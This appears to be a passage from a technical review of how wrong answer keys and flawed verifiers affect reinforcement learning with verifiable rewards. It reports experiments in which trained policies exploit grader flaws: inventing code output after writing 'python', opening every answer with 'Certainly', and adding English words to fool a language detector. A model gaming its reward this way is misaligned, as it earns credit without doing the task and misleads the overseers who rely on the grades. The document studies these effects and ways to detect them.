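A related experiment suggests that a model's own errors often have little in common. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) graded responses by majority vote, using the most common answer in each group as the key. They compared the resulting update with the one correct keys would have produced from the same responses. The difference consists of shrinkage, where the update moves less far in the correct direction and so loses signal, and misdirection, where it also moves in some other direction, which could teach the policy something wrong.

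Wilson and colleagues measured how well the gradients of different problems aligned for Qwen3-4B-Base. On problems where the majority vote was right, the average cosine between correct gradients was 0.022. On problems where it was wrong, the errors it introduced had an average cosine of about 0.0002, no higher than for a completely random reward. Since the errors shared almost no direction, they mostly canceled within a batch. After 20 steps, the majority-vote update contained 98% of the correct update and pointed 14 degrees away from it.

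This held even for the problems with wrong votes. In the first batch, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, yet the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of those problems. At common batch sizes, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it, and the rest came from the other problems.

The direction of the expected update depended much more on the pattern of the errors than on their number. Using Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Wilson and colleagues flipped about 20% of the correct grades in two ways. With random flips, the expected update had a cosine of about 1 with the correct update. When they flipped the grades of the longest correct responses and the shortest wrong ones, the cosine dropped to 0.29. When they flipped 31% this way, it was negative, so the update pointed away from the correct one.

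Much of the loss in Zhu and Kang's experiment was probably also lost signal, but the two settings differ. Majority votes are often right and change as the policy improves, whereas Zhu and Kang's keys were all wrong and never changed. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from a frozen copy of the starting model reproduced much less of the correct update than fresh votes did, even though they were nearly as accurate. On MATH-500, taking the majority of 64 answers gave 77.2% accuracy after training on fresh votes and 84.5% after training on correct keys, even though the individual updates were very similar.

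Errors can also become clustered during training when the answer key comes from the model's own answers. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a majority-vote run with Qwen3-1.7B-Base in which the policy came to answer "1" to almost every problem. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while its training reward rose. As "1" became the most common answer to more and more problems, it also became the key for them, so training rewarded the same response on each one. A fixed answer key does not change with the policy, so this loop could not have caused Zhu and Kang's losses.

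### Random integers and the untrained model

The worst results came from answer keys that were unrelated to the problems. When Zhu and Kang replaced every key with a random integer from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. The loss of useful signal cannot explain this drop by itself, because a model that learned nothing would have kept its original accuracy. Training must have caused some harmful change that carried over to new problems.

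The experiment does not show what that change was. One possibility is that the policy learned to give integers everywhere, including on problems where the answer is an expression. The keys were all integers between 1 and 1,000, so an integer in that range had a small chance of matching the key on any problem, while a fraction or a negative number had none. Giving integers could therefore raise the policy's reward slightly, and with no correct keys in the training set, nothing would discourage it.

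Another possibility is that a series of unrelated updates gradually degraded the policy's skills. Zhu and Kang used 64 problems per step with 16 rollouts each, or 1,024 rollouts per step. Even if every rollout gave an integer in the right range, only about one per step would match its key. That response would get an advantage of +3.87 and the other fifteen in its group −0.26, while nearly all the other groups would contribute nothing. Each update would then mostly reinforce one lucky guess. Many optimizers rescale small gradients, so an update based on so little signal could still change the model considerably.

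Both explanations are speculative, because Zhu and Kang did not report what the damaged model wrote. Whichever is right, the result is weak evidence of how a few random misprints among thousands of correct keys would affect training. The policy rarely matches such a misprint, and when it does, the update also includes gradients from many correctly graded problems. When all the keys were random, the policy had almost nothing to learn from except the rare matches.

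### Database queries before and after correction

Zhu and Kang also tested errors that human annotators had made in BIRD, a collection of questions about databases. Each question has a reference query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data. The verifier runs the model's query and the reference query and compares the results. If an annotator left a condition out of the reference query, the verifier rejects correct queries and rewards those that omit the same condition.

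They sampled 600 questions from BIRD's training set and found errors in 372 of them, or 62%. One author proposed each correction, another checked it, and a third settled disagreements. They then trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and the corrected versions. On a separate set of verified questions, the models trained on the original version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. The loss therefore also occurs with large models and naturally occurring errors.

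This comparison is less clear evidence about single mistakes because correcting a query both removes a misleading reward and adds a useful one. The corrections raised the number of questions with sound entries from 228 to all 600, so the corrected version should train a better model even if the wrong queries taught the policy nothing. A third run on only the 228 sound questions would show how much of the performance loss came from missing examples and how much from wrong queries. The math experiments also lack this control.

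The wrong queries may also share more patterns than misprints do. An annotator who regularly forgets to remove duplicates, or who always reads an ambiguous word the same way, creates a convention that a policy can learn and apply to other questions. Zhu and Kang did not measure how often such patterns recur in BIRD. Learned behavior could therefore account for some of the losses, but the benchmark scores do not distinguish its effect from that of lost signal.

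The runs also differed in how often the policy met the same mistake:

| Training run | Passes over each problem | Rollouts per problem |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP, 400 steps | 3.2 on average | about 26 |
| MBPP, 800 steps | 6.4 on average | about 51 |
| Math with the model's own wrong answers | 3 | 48 |
| BIRD | 10 | 160 |

The math model trained only on wrong keys performed best after about 200 steps, or one epoch, and then got worse. Yang and colleagues also saw performance on misgraded problems improve early and then decline. On BIRD, the policy had ten chances to fit each wrong query, but the tests used different questions, so they can't be used to tell how many of those queries it memorized.

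## Repeated training on the same problem and memorized wrong answers

If a problem's answer key is wrong, training rewards the same wrong answer each time the problem comes up. With enough repetition, a policy can learn to give that answer routinely.

### From a rare answer to the usual one

The policy first has to produce the wrong answer in the answer key by chance. If each rollout has a 1% chance of ending with that answer, at least one of the eight rollouts in a visit to the problem will do so only 7.7% of the time. Over fifty visits, the chance of at least one such rollout is 98%.

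| Probability per rollout | 1 visit | 3 visits | 10 visits | 50 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 7.7% | 33% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 21% | 55% | 98% |
| 5% | 34% | 71% | 98% | nearly 100% |

These figures are based on independent rollouts and a probability of a match that stays constant until the first match. On these figures, training for a few epochs leaves most rare wrong answers undiscovered, but training for dozens of epochs uncovers many of them.

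When a match occurs, the update makes the wrong answer more likely, so the next visit has a better chance of producing it again. A simple model shows how this builds up. Let p be the probability of the keyed wrong answer, and suppose that a single parameter controls its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), without affecting any other problem. Suppose also that nothing else changes these log-odds and that clipping plays no role. If k of G rollouts match the key, the GRPO advantages then combine to

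    change in log-odds = a × √(k(G − k)) / G

where a is the step size. The fraction is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It is zero if no rollout matches, largest if half of them do, and zero again if all of them do.

Nobody has measured a for a typical run. As an illustration, choose it so that a lone match among eight rollouts raises the odds of the wrong answer by 10%. Following the average push from a starting probability of 1%, the wrong answer would grow as follows:

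| Probability of the wrong answer | Visits needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | about 70 |
| 5% | about 115 |
| 10% | about 130 |
| 50% | about 150 |
| 90% | about 175 |

Most of the visits go into raising the wrong answer's probability by the first few percentage points, because the policy rarely gives an answer that matches the wrong key. Once matches are common, the probability rises quickly. On a multiple-choice question where the policy initially chooses the wrongly keyed letter 25% of the time, the same step size takes it to 50% in about nine visits and to 90% in about 31. Halving the step size doubles all these visit counts.

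When nearly every rollout gives the wrong answer, the problem has little further effect on training, because equal rewards produce zero advantages. If one rollout in eight still gives the right answer, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65, which makes it hard for the policy to return to that answer.

The model leaves out the effect of training on correctly graded problems, which can also make the wrong answer to a misgraded problem less likely. Suppose these other updates reduce the odds of the wrong answer by 2% between visits to the misgraded problem. With the step size above, a wrong answer with a probability below about 3% then fades, while a more common one still grows. If the reduction is only 1%, the threshold drops to about 1.4%. The effect should weaken as the policy masters the correctly graded problems. A wrong answer that was fading early in training could then start to grow,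 provided the policy still produces it occasionally.

The assumed 10% is probably too high for a large batch, where Wilson and colleagues found that other problems account for nearly all of the change in a model's response. The wrong answer key matters mainly because its effect accumulates, so the flat share of suspect programs in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, where each task came up at most about six times, is weak evidence of what fifty visits would do.

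### Training on a single problem

The most extreme case of repetition is training on a single problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which every batch held 128 copies of the same math problem, with eight rollouts sampled for each copy, for a total of 1,024 attempts per step. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 36.0% to about 74% on MATH-500. Training on 1,209 problems gave about the same result.

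The problem is to find the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. The correct answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.70, but the answer key lists 12.8. Before training, the model answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of 128 samples and 12.8 in 6.3%. Within 100 steps, it was earning the reward almost every time, having memorized the key's less accurate answer in place of the one it usually gave.

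After the model had learned to give the keyed answer reliably, its benchmark scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps. Its responses to the sail problem it was training on stayed readable until about step 1,400, after some 1.4 million attempts. By step 1,860, those responses had become long, unintelligible text in several languages, mixed with the correct calculation. The model still scored 74% on MATH-500 at that step, and its test responses were still normal. Training on a second problem led to similar overfitting after about 1,800 steps.

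An entropy bonus, a term in the objective that rewards varied output, allowed training to continue for so long. The bonus caused occasional failures even after the model had learned to solve the problem, and a rare failure in a group gets a large negative advantage. Without the bonus, the model improved little after step 150.

Much of the improvement came from learning to finish answers, not from learning mathematics from the sail problem. The original model often repeated itself until it ran out of space. When Wang and colleagues rewarded it only for putting an answer in a box, its score on MATH-500 rose from 36% to about 65%. The benchmark scores of the one-problem runs should therefore be compared with this 65% as well as with the starting 36%.

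### Wrong keys that the model can and cannot guess

Wang and colleagues also changed the answer key of the sail problem and trained a model on each version. The scores come from the best checkpoint for each benchmark. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 competition problems.

| Key | Did the model learn to give it? | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8, the original key | yes | 74.8% | 17.5% |
| 12.7, the more accurate answer | yes | 73.4% | 17.9% |
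| 4, wrong but guessable | yes | 57.0% | 9.2% |
| A long arbitrary number | no | 64.4% | 9.6% |
| No reward, only the entropy bonus and regularization | no | 65.4% | 7.1% |

The arbitrary number had much the same effect as no key, as one would expect of an inactive label. With the guessable 4 as the key, the model learned to give that answer on the sail problem and scored about seven points lower on MATH-500 than the model that could not match its key. In this case, memorizing a wrong answer seems to have hurt performance on other problems.

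The comparison is weaker than it looks, however, because scores also varied with the choice of problem. Training only on a different problem, whose wrong key the model almost never matched, gave a best MATH-500 score of 54.0%, and training on a problem that was too hard for the model gave 45.0%. Unreachable keys therefore led to scores from 45% to 64%. The runs with the key 4 and the arbitrary number used the same problem, which makes them fairer to compare, but there was only one run of each. Picking the best checkpoint may also hide damage, since the model could have learned to finish its answers before it learned the wrong key.

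The same wrong-key problem shows that an unreachable error can remain in a larger training set for many epochs without doing harm. To choose their problems, Wang and colleagues first trained on all 1,209 for 500 steps, or about 53 epochs, and ranked them by how much the model's success rate varied between epochs. The problem with the wrong key ranked 1,207th, so its success rate hardly changed, presumably staying at or near zero. The sail problem ranked first, which would fit an answer that started at about 6% and became common, although a fluctuating success rate would also produce a high rank.

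In a separate test, Wang and colleagues replaced a random share of the 1,209 answer keys with wrong ones, made by adding or subtracting a number up to ten or by changing the sign. The model's average score on six math benchmarks was 35.9% with the original keys, 34.6% with 60% wrong keys and 31.2% with 90% wrong keys. The score with 90% wrong keys was lower than the 35.0% the model reached when trained on only the sail problem, so the roughly 120 problems that still had correct keys did not fully make up for the nearly 1,100 with wrong ones.

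### How mislabeled problems fall behind

In Yang and colleagues' runs on 800 math problems, accuracy at first improved on the mislabeled problems as well as the correctly labeled ones. The model, Qwen3-4B-Base, attempted each problem eight times, and the most common answer counted as its answer. When half of the answer keys were wrong but matched answers the model could produce, accuracy on both halves rose to over 60% and then stalled. When the wrong keys were answers the model could not produce, accuracy rose to over 70% before leveling off. In both cases, the model initially learned right answers to the mislabeled problems even though it was never rewarded for them.

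Yang and colleagues' formula for the drift between right and wrong answers may explain why the mislabeled problems later fell behind. In the formula, correctly labeled problems help in proportion to their advantages, which shrink as the model solves those problems more consistently. If 20% of answer keys are wrong and the coupling γ is 0.5, the drift favors the right answer only while the advantages on correctly labeled problems are at least half as large as those on mislabeled ones. The theorem covers only the early phase of training, so applying it to later training is a conjecture.

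Accuracy can also lag on mislabeled problems without any memorization, because the model gets direct reward for right answers only on correctly labeled problems. Researchers can distinguish memorization from this lag by checking whether the model's wrong answers match the incorrect labels. Yang and colleagues tracked this and found that on mislabeled problems, the model at first preferred the right answers to the incorrect labels.

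The final scores show how much more harm the reachable keys did. The untrained model averaged 24.8% on six math benchmarks.

| Share of wrong keys | Unreachable keys | Reachable keys | Unreachable, with label refinement | Reachable, with label refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% | 44.9% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% | 44.9% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% | 38.9% | 37.2% |
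| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% | 37.4% | 25.1% |

When 90% of the keys were wrong but unreachable, the model could learn from only 80 problems, yet it still scored more than eleven points higher than the untrained model. When 90% were wrong and reachable, it scored lower than it had before training. Yang and colleagues also tested the models on science and general-knowledge questions, where the difference appeared at a lower share of wrong keys. With 50% wrong keys, the average score on these questions was 57.2% for unreachable keys and 49.1% for reachable ones.

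The reachable keys came from the model's own current mistakes, so they were close to a worst case compared with ordinary misprints. No run had all keys correct, so the table cannot show how much harm the first 10% of wrong keys did.

### Correcting keys while the model improves

The early phase offers a chance to repair the data, since the model may know the right answer to a mislabeled problem before the wrong key wins. Yang and colleagues use it in a method called online label refinement. For the first four or five epochs, training uses the original keys, and the program records the most common answer to each problem and the share of rollouts that gave it. After that, it replaces a key with the model's most common answer if two conditions hold:

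- The share has been rising by more than 0.05 per epoch, according to a straight line fitted to its history.
- The current most common answer is also the one that has most often come first in earlier epochs.

For example, suppose the same answer is the most common in five successive epochs, appearing in 3, 4, 4, 5 and then 6 of the eight rollouts. The fitted slope of its share is 0.0875 per epoch, so the method would make that answer the new key. An answer that appeared in 6 of the eight rollouts in every epoch would not qualify, because its slope would be zero.

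In the run with 50% reachable wrong keys, answers that passed both tests were correct more than 90% of the time. Dropping either test lowered selection accuracy by about 20 points. Refinement raised the final math average from 35.5% to 41.9% for reachable keys and from 36.1% to 44.9% for unreachable ones.

These gains depend heavily on the settings. With a slope threshold of 0.05 and a wait of four epochs, the result for reachable keys was 41.9%. It fell to 35.4% with a threshold of 0.025, no better than without refinement, and to 36.8% with a threshold of 0.075. Waiting six epochs lowered it to 37.1%. There is no obvious reason why such small changes should matter so much, so the best results may be partly luck. Refinement also helped other models less, adding between 0.3 and 1.2 points to the math average on Qwen3-8B-Base and a distilled Llama model.

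An older method for finding wrong labels did worse than random selection in this setting. Supervised classifiers tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones, as Chatterjee's network did on MNIST, so researchers often treat the examples with the lowest early loss as clean. When Yang and colleagues selected problems this way in the run with 50% reachable wrong keys, the math average was 18.1%, compared with 34.8% for random selection. In RLVR, a loss near zero often means only that all the rollouts earned the same reward, so the method favored problems that provided little training signal, whether or not their keys were right.

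### When a memorized answer affects other problems

In the one-problem experiments, the model that learned to answer 12.8 later wrote gibberish on its training problem but did well on everything else. The model that learned to answer 4 did worse on other problems too.

One plausible explanation is that rewarding 12.8 rewards nearly the whole correct solution. To get 12.8, the model still has to set up the equation, find the constant and take a cube root, and only the last bit of arithmetic is wrong. The model can only get 4 by going wrong earlier or abandoning the calculation, and a habit of doing either could harm its work on other problems. Wang and colleagues did not analyze how the model arrived at 4, so this remains a hypothesis.

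A supervised experiment supports the idea that a solution can contain useful reasoning even when its final answer is wrong. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo3-7B to imitate long worked solutions from a stronger model, using either only solutions with correct final answers or only solutions with wrong ones. After 16 epochs, the model trained on wrong solutions scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 29.3% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 37.3% and 23.4% for the model trained on correct solutions. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the wrong solutions were more instructive because they came from harder problems.

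The result does not apply directly to a wrong answer key in RLVR. Imitation reinforces every step of a solution, including the correct ones, whereas a GRPO update acts mostly on what distinguishes rewarded rollouts from the others. If a wrong key rewards a particular mistake, that mistake gets a larger share of the update than it would in imitation.

The effect of a wrong key also depends on the rest of the training set. In the run with the key 4, every reward the model received was for a wrong answer. If the same key were one of a thousand, a general tendency to abandon calculations would reduce the model's rewards on the other 999 problems, while associating the wording of the sail problem with the answer 4 would not. Training on many correctly graded problems should therefore favor memorization that doesn't affect other problems. Yang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since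 the model collapsed only when 90% of its keys were wrong and reachable. But with 10% wrong keys, the model scored 6.3 points lower when those keys were reachable than when they were unreachable, and benchmark scores are not enough to tell whether the difference came from a bad habit spreading to other problems or from weaker learning.

### How many epochs are safe

RLVR experiments vary widely in how many passes they make over the training problems, from less than one in Lv and colleagues' runs to about 33 in Plesner and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues trained a model on 1,209 problems for 2,000 steps, or roughly 210 epochs, and it still had not learned to earn the reward on all of them. Its benchmark scores stopped improving about halfway through.

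With mostly correct answer keys, moderate repetition does little harm. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) kept the total number of training examples fixed and varied how many were repeats. Up to 25 passes over a smaller set gave about the same error on held-out problems as using each problem once, but at 100 passes the models clearly overfitted. Signs of trouble can appear after fewer passes. In a 13-epoch run described in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), a model learned to write programs in Dafny, a language that can prove a program meets its specification. Its validation score peaked at step 430 and then diverged from the training reward. Some of the programs exploited weak specifications, so memorization may not be the only cause.

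These limits come from curated data and do not show how many passes are safe when some answer keys are wrong. Repeating a correctly graded problem mostly gives the policy more practice, but repeating a misgraded one can make it memorize an otherwise harmless wrong answer. If a few percent of the keys are wrong and reachable, a run should tolerate more than one epoch, the point at which Zhu and Kang's all-wrong run peaked, but probably fewer than 25 if the goal is to avoid memorizing those keys.

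Supervised training is a poor guide here because repetition often helps it. Kopiczko and colleagues found that 128 epochs on 400 worked solutions beat one epoch on 51,200 by 12 to 26 percentage points, and that the gains leveled off only once the model had memorized the solutions completely. But supervised training gives the model the full solution from the first pass, while in RLVR extra passes also give the policy more chances to produce, by chance, a wrong answer that matches the key and earns a reward.

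### Dataset size and the time between visits

For a given amount of training, a larger set of problems means fewer visits to each. Suppose a training run consists of 50,000 visits with eight rollouts each. With 10,000 problems, each gets five visits, and a wrong answer with a 1% probability per rollout appears on about a third of the problems whose answer key contains it. With 1,000 problems, each gets fifty visits, so the wrong answer appears on nearly all of them and its probability has far more opportunities to grow.

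When Yang and colleagues used 4,000 problems instead of 800, still with half of the keys wrong, the math average rose from 35.5% to 37.8% for reachable keys and from 36.1% to 40.5% for unreachable ones. Less memorization might explain part of the gain for reachable keys. But the larger set also had five times as many correctly labeled problems, which is probably why the runs with unreachable keys improved too.

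With more problems, more time also passes before a model sees each one again, and it may partly forget what it memorized. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng et al., 2026) studied this in pretraining with a 100-million-parameter model. The model trained repeatedly on the same 0.8 billion tokens of mathematical text, mixed with different amounts of web text to vary the time between repetitions. Its MATH-500 accuracy peaked after about 30 passes when each pass contained 0.85 billion tokens in total, and after about 175 when each contained 1.6 billion. Doubling the interval again made little difference. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion for linear regression, where the number of useful repetitions grows with the size of the dataset.

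Forgetting should help keep a model from memorizing wrong answer keys in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Each time the model trains on a misgraded problem, it shifts only slightly toward the wrong answer, and updates from other problems can partly undo that shift before the problem comes up again. Nobody has tested this with deliberately misgraded problems.

### Removing a problem or relabeling it

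A developer who suspects a key is wrong can delete the problem or replace the key. Yang and colleagues' runs with unreachable keys suggest what deletion would achieve, because those problems took up rollouts but the model learned almost nothing from them. With 10% wrong keys, making them unreachable gained 6.3 points, slightly more than the 5.8 points that refinement gained with reachable ones. At 50%, it gained only 0.6 points, probably because the model had too few useful problems left, while refinement gained 6.4. Deletion therefore looks safer when only a few problems are suspect, and relabeling becomes attractive when errors are so common that deletion would remove much of the data.

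Relabeling from the model's own answers can replace a correct key with a common mistake if the model is confidently wrong. Training can then reward that mistake, because the model already produces it. The most common answer is often wrong if relabeling happens too early, and if it happens too late, that answer may be a wrong key the model has memorized, which its growing confidence makes look correct. Answers logged in the first few epochs, before any wrong key has had much effect, are therefore more useful for finding errors than answers from the end of training.

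## Mistakes that look separate but share a feature

Suppose an auditor reviews wrong answers that a math checker accepted. One comes from a question about a city's population, another from a compound-interest problem and a third from a count of possible card hands. Each answer is off by one. The mistakes look isolated because the problems differ in topic, source and method, but the size of the correct answer predicts all of them, since it is 10,000 or more in each case.

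One of the four checkers that Xin audited behaves this way. It accepts any number that differs from the reference by at most one part in ten thousand, so it accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000 but rejects 9,998 when the reference is 9,999. Xin gave it 1,287 answers that were off by one. The checker rejected all 1,081 with a reference below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with a reference of 10,000 or more. The average acceptance rate, 16.0%, does not show this threshold.

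A policy could in principle turn this into a habit. Rounding a whole number to five significant digits changes it by at most half of one part in ten thousand, so 1,234,600 passes for 1,234,567. Numbers with five digits or fewer don't change. A policy that always rounded this way would keep its full training reward and get many large answers wrong. But an exact answer earns the same reward, so training favors rounding only if it helps the policy pass more often, for example because it has fewer digits to get right. Xin did not train any models, so this remains untested.

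### Where shared features come from

Clusters often start with the way people build a dataset. If one language model writes the tests for thousands of programming problems, the tests miss the same kinds of bugs throughout. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that tests written by language models concentrate on the mistakes that such models make. They often miss other bugs, such as integer overflow, where a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it, so they missed bugs in human-written programs much more often than bugs in model-written ones. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) describes the tests in CodeContests+, a collection with about 100 generated tests per problem, as strikingly similar to each other. Such tests may check far less than the same number of varied tests would.

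A policy also tends to repeat its own bugs. *Coding Triangle* (2025) compared wrong programs by which tests they failed, and found that programs from the same model resemble each other more than programs by different people do. If the tests miss a bug typical of the policy, the policy can earn rewards for it on many problems. Tests written by a language model at least target this kind of bug, so their shared blind spots are less dangerous than they would be if the policy made mistakes like a human programmer's.

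Annotators create clusters when they apply the same wrong convention repeatedly. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 498 questions from a development set of BIRD, the database collection whose training questions Zhu and Kang corrected. They found errors in 263, and many errors recur:

- Five queries about California schools leave out the condition that separates schools from school districts.
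- Five queries about Formula 1 ignore drivers who finished one or more laps behind the winner.
- Nine queries about patients calculate age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year, whether or not the birthday has passed.

*SALUS* (2026), another audit of BIRD, describes reference queries that return a single row even when several rows tie for first place.

Some of these conventions couldn't teach a policy anything new. In the age questions, the wrong formula is part of the prompt, so a policy that uses it is following instructions. A habit that the prompt doesn't mention is a better test. Jin and colleagues looked at twelve questions where correcting only the reference query turned one agent's failing grade into a pass. In five of them, the annotator had left out the keyword DISTINCT and so counted duplicates. A different model, fine-tuned for database questions, lost credit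 on two questions after the correction because it had left out the same keyword. It may have learned the omission from the annotators' queries, but two cases are too few to rule out an ordinary mistake.

The tests for thousands of problems can also miss the same kind of edge case. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 46% of the programs that pass the tests in CodeContests, a set of competition problems, are correct but too slow. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced CodeContests, calls these "slow positives". Extra tests and filtering had cut the rate of false positives from 62% to 4%, but most of the new tests were variations on existing inputs, and such variations are rarely the worst case for a slow program.

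He and colleagues give the example of adding up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks each path separately. In a random tree with 100,000 nodes, a typical path has around a dozen steps, so the program takes about a million steps in total. If the tree is a single long chain, it takes about five billion. A policy trained without such chains in its tests could learn to write a naive program for every problem, although each program would look different.

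Sometimes the shared feature is a short list of possible answers. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) points out that multiple-choice and true-or-false questions reward guessing even when every answer key is correct. In its experiments with this and other loopholes, training accuracy rose sharply while test accuracy stalled or fluctuated.

### Learning a trick from problems seen only once

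The decimal-sum experiments by Egashira and colleagues show most clearly that a policy can learn from a cluster of grading mistakes and apply the lesson to new problems. Each training step used 64 new sums of three to six terms, with four rollouts per sum. None of the 32,000 sums repeated over the 500 steps, so the policy could not memorize the answer to a particular sum.

Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with verifiers that rewarded correct answers but also certain wrong ones. They tested the models on 500 new sums, sampling 16 responses to each. Before training, Qwen solved 20.6% of the sums and OLMo 16.2%, with the same sampling settings as in training.

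| Wrong responses that earned the reward | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Half of them, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Answers within 100% of the correct one | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Responses containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Responses containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random false positives did little damage even when half of the wrong responses earned the reward. Rewarding every response that contained a particular keyword did much more damage, which depended on the keyword. With "Certainly", the policy learned to open its responses with that word and then mostly worked the sum out correctly. Once nearly every response contained the word and so earned the reward, the advantages fell to zero and the policy stopped improving. With "python", it learned to write code and make up the output, as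 described earlier.

The two keywords also had different effects on Qwen's ability to do arithmetic. Given sixteen attempts at each sum, the model trained on "Certainly" got at least one attempt right on 90.0% of the sums, almost the same as the 91.0% for the cleanly trained model. It could still do the arithmetic, but less reliably. The model trained on "python" got at least one attempt right on only 4.0%, compared with 86.2% before training.

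Near-miss answers had a similar effect to "Certainly". With a tolerance of 10%, the verifier accepts any answer between about 71.7 and 87.6 when the correct answer is 79.637. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly all of the policy's wrong answers, which left little to learn from. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range by keeping only the part above or only the part below the correct answer. The verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo. This is probably because errors on both sides of the correct answer push the policy in opposite directions, while errors on one side all push it to overestimate or all push it to underestimate.

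These patterns held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. But all the experiments used the same kind of arithmetic problem, and the researchers chose the features. On messier tasks, a policy may find a shared feature later or not at all.

Clusters of false negatives can also teach a behavior. In one experiment, the verifier rejected every response in English, even correct ones. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, with a delay. The policy still had to solve the problem to earn the reward, which is why clustered false negatives usually do less harm than clustered false positives. If the verifier rejects every response to a whole category of problems, nothing the policy tries can earn the reward, so it learns nothing from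 that category.

### Conditional advantage and initial frequency

Why did "python" ruin the policy when "Certainly" only stopped it from reaching full accuracy? Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with the conditional advantage introduced earlier. If S_t is the set of sampled responses that contain a feature t, such as a phrase, and A*(y) is the advantage that a correct verifier would give response y, then

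    C(t) = (1 / |S_t|) × Σ A*(y), summed over all y in S_t

Suppose a group has two right answers and two wrong ones. A correct verifier gives them advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If both right answers and one wrong answer contain the phrase, the phrase's conditional advantage in this group is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 ≈ +0.33. A positive value means the phrase tends to appear in responses that are better than their group's average, and a negative value means the opposite.

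To choose the 51 phrases described earlier, they sampled 9,216 responses from the untrained OLMo model. After they dropped phrases that contained symbols or numbers, 148 phrases in the chosen frequency range remained. They used all 29 with positive conditional advantage and 22 of the 119 with negative conditional advantage. Each run was to last 300 steps, though 18 of them hit a time limit first. The results fell into a simple pattern:

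| | Phrase goes with right answers | Phrase goes with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| More common at the start | It spreads and learning stalls | It spreads and accuracy collapses |
| Less common at the start | It spreads and learning stalls | It fades and training is close to normal |

A phrase that goes with right answers, such as "to the result", does limited harm. The model came to write phrases like "add 740.756 to the result" at every addition step, which is a valid way to do the sum. By contrast, "reason step by" is part of the instructions, so the easiest way to produce it is to repeat them.

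Gupta and Joshi's summary, that the loss of accuracy follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency, is too simple for the four phrases described earlier. The product is −0.017 for "reason step by", which destroyed the policy; −0.008 for "let me verify", which did almost nothing; and +0.033 for "to the result", which did moderate damage. The frequency seems to determine whether a phrase that goes with wrong answers takes hold, and the sign of the conditional advantage determines what happens once it does.

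Measuring conditional advantage also requires correct grades for a large sample. A phrase that occurs in 5% of 9,216 responses appears in about 460 of them, enough to estimate its conditional advantage to within roughly ±0.1. In a sample of 1,000 responses, it would appear in about 50, and the margin would grow to almost ±0.3, too wide to distinguish a value of −0.14 from zero.

Real clusters usually affect only part of a training set, so correct grades on the rest might stop a bad habit. Egashira and colleagues tested something similar by switching to a correct verifier at regular intervals. When they used it on every tenth step, most of the runs that had stalled were only delayed. The "python" runs still collapsed unless every second step was graded correctly. Even when accuracy recovered, the policy usually kept the rewarded feature and combined it with correct reasoning. Correct grades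 penalize wrong answers, so they give the policy no reason to drop a habit that can accompany right ones.

### Features the policy did not exploit

Some verifiers in these experiments had a consistent flaw that the policy never exploited much. For example, it made little use of the length windows described earlier because they were hard to hit. But in a few runs with wide windows, the verifier ended up accepting about half of the wrong responses, and learning stalled as it had with "Certainly".

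To be learned, a trick must also earn more reward than answering correctly. Using the word "python" did not when it was rewarded only half the time. When 80% of the wrong responses containing the word were rewarded, Qwen's accuracy at first seemed to be collapsing, but it began to recover after about 100 steps.

A policy can't learn from a response it never gives. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow requests (instruction tuning). The model never wrote the word during training, so it learned the arithmetic as if the verifier were correct. It was more vulnerable to other flaws. It stalled at a much lower level with "Certainly", and with near-miss answers its accuracy collapsed at every tolerance except the smallest, one part in ten thousand. A verifier flaw that is harmless for one model can therefore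 be serious for another.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a prediction. They studied language models that judge math answers and sometimes accept an empty response such as a single "{" or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 such patterns, they calculated its exposure, the number of rewarded responses it should produce per training step:

    exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × share the judge accepts

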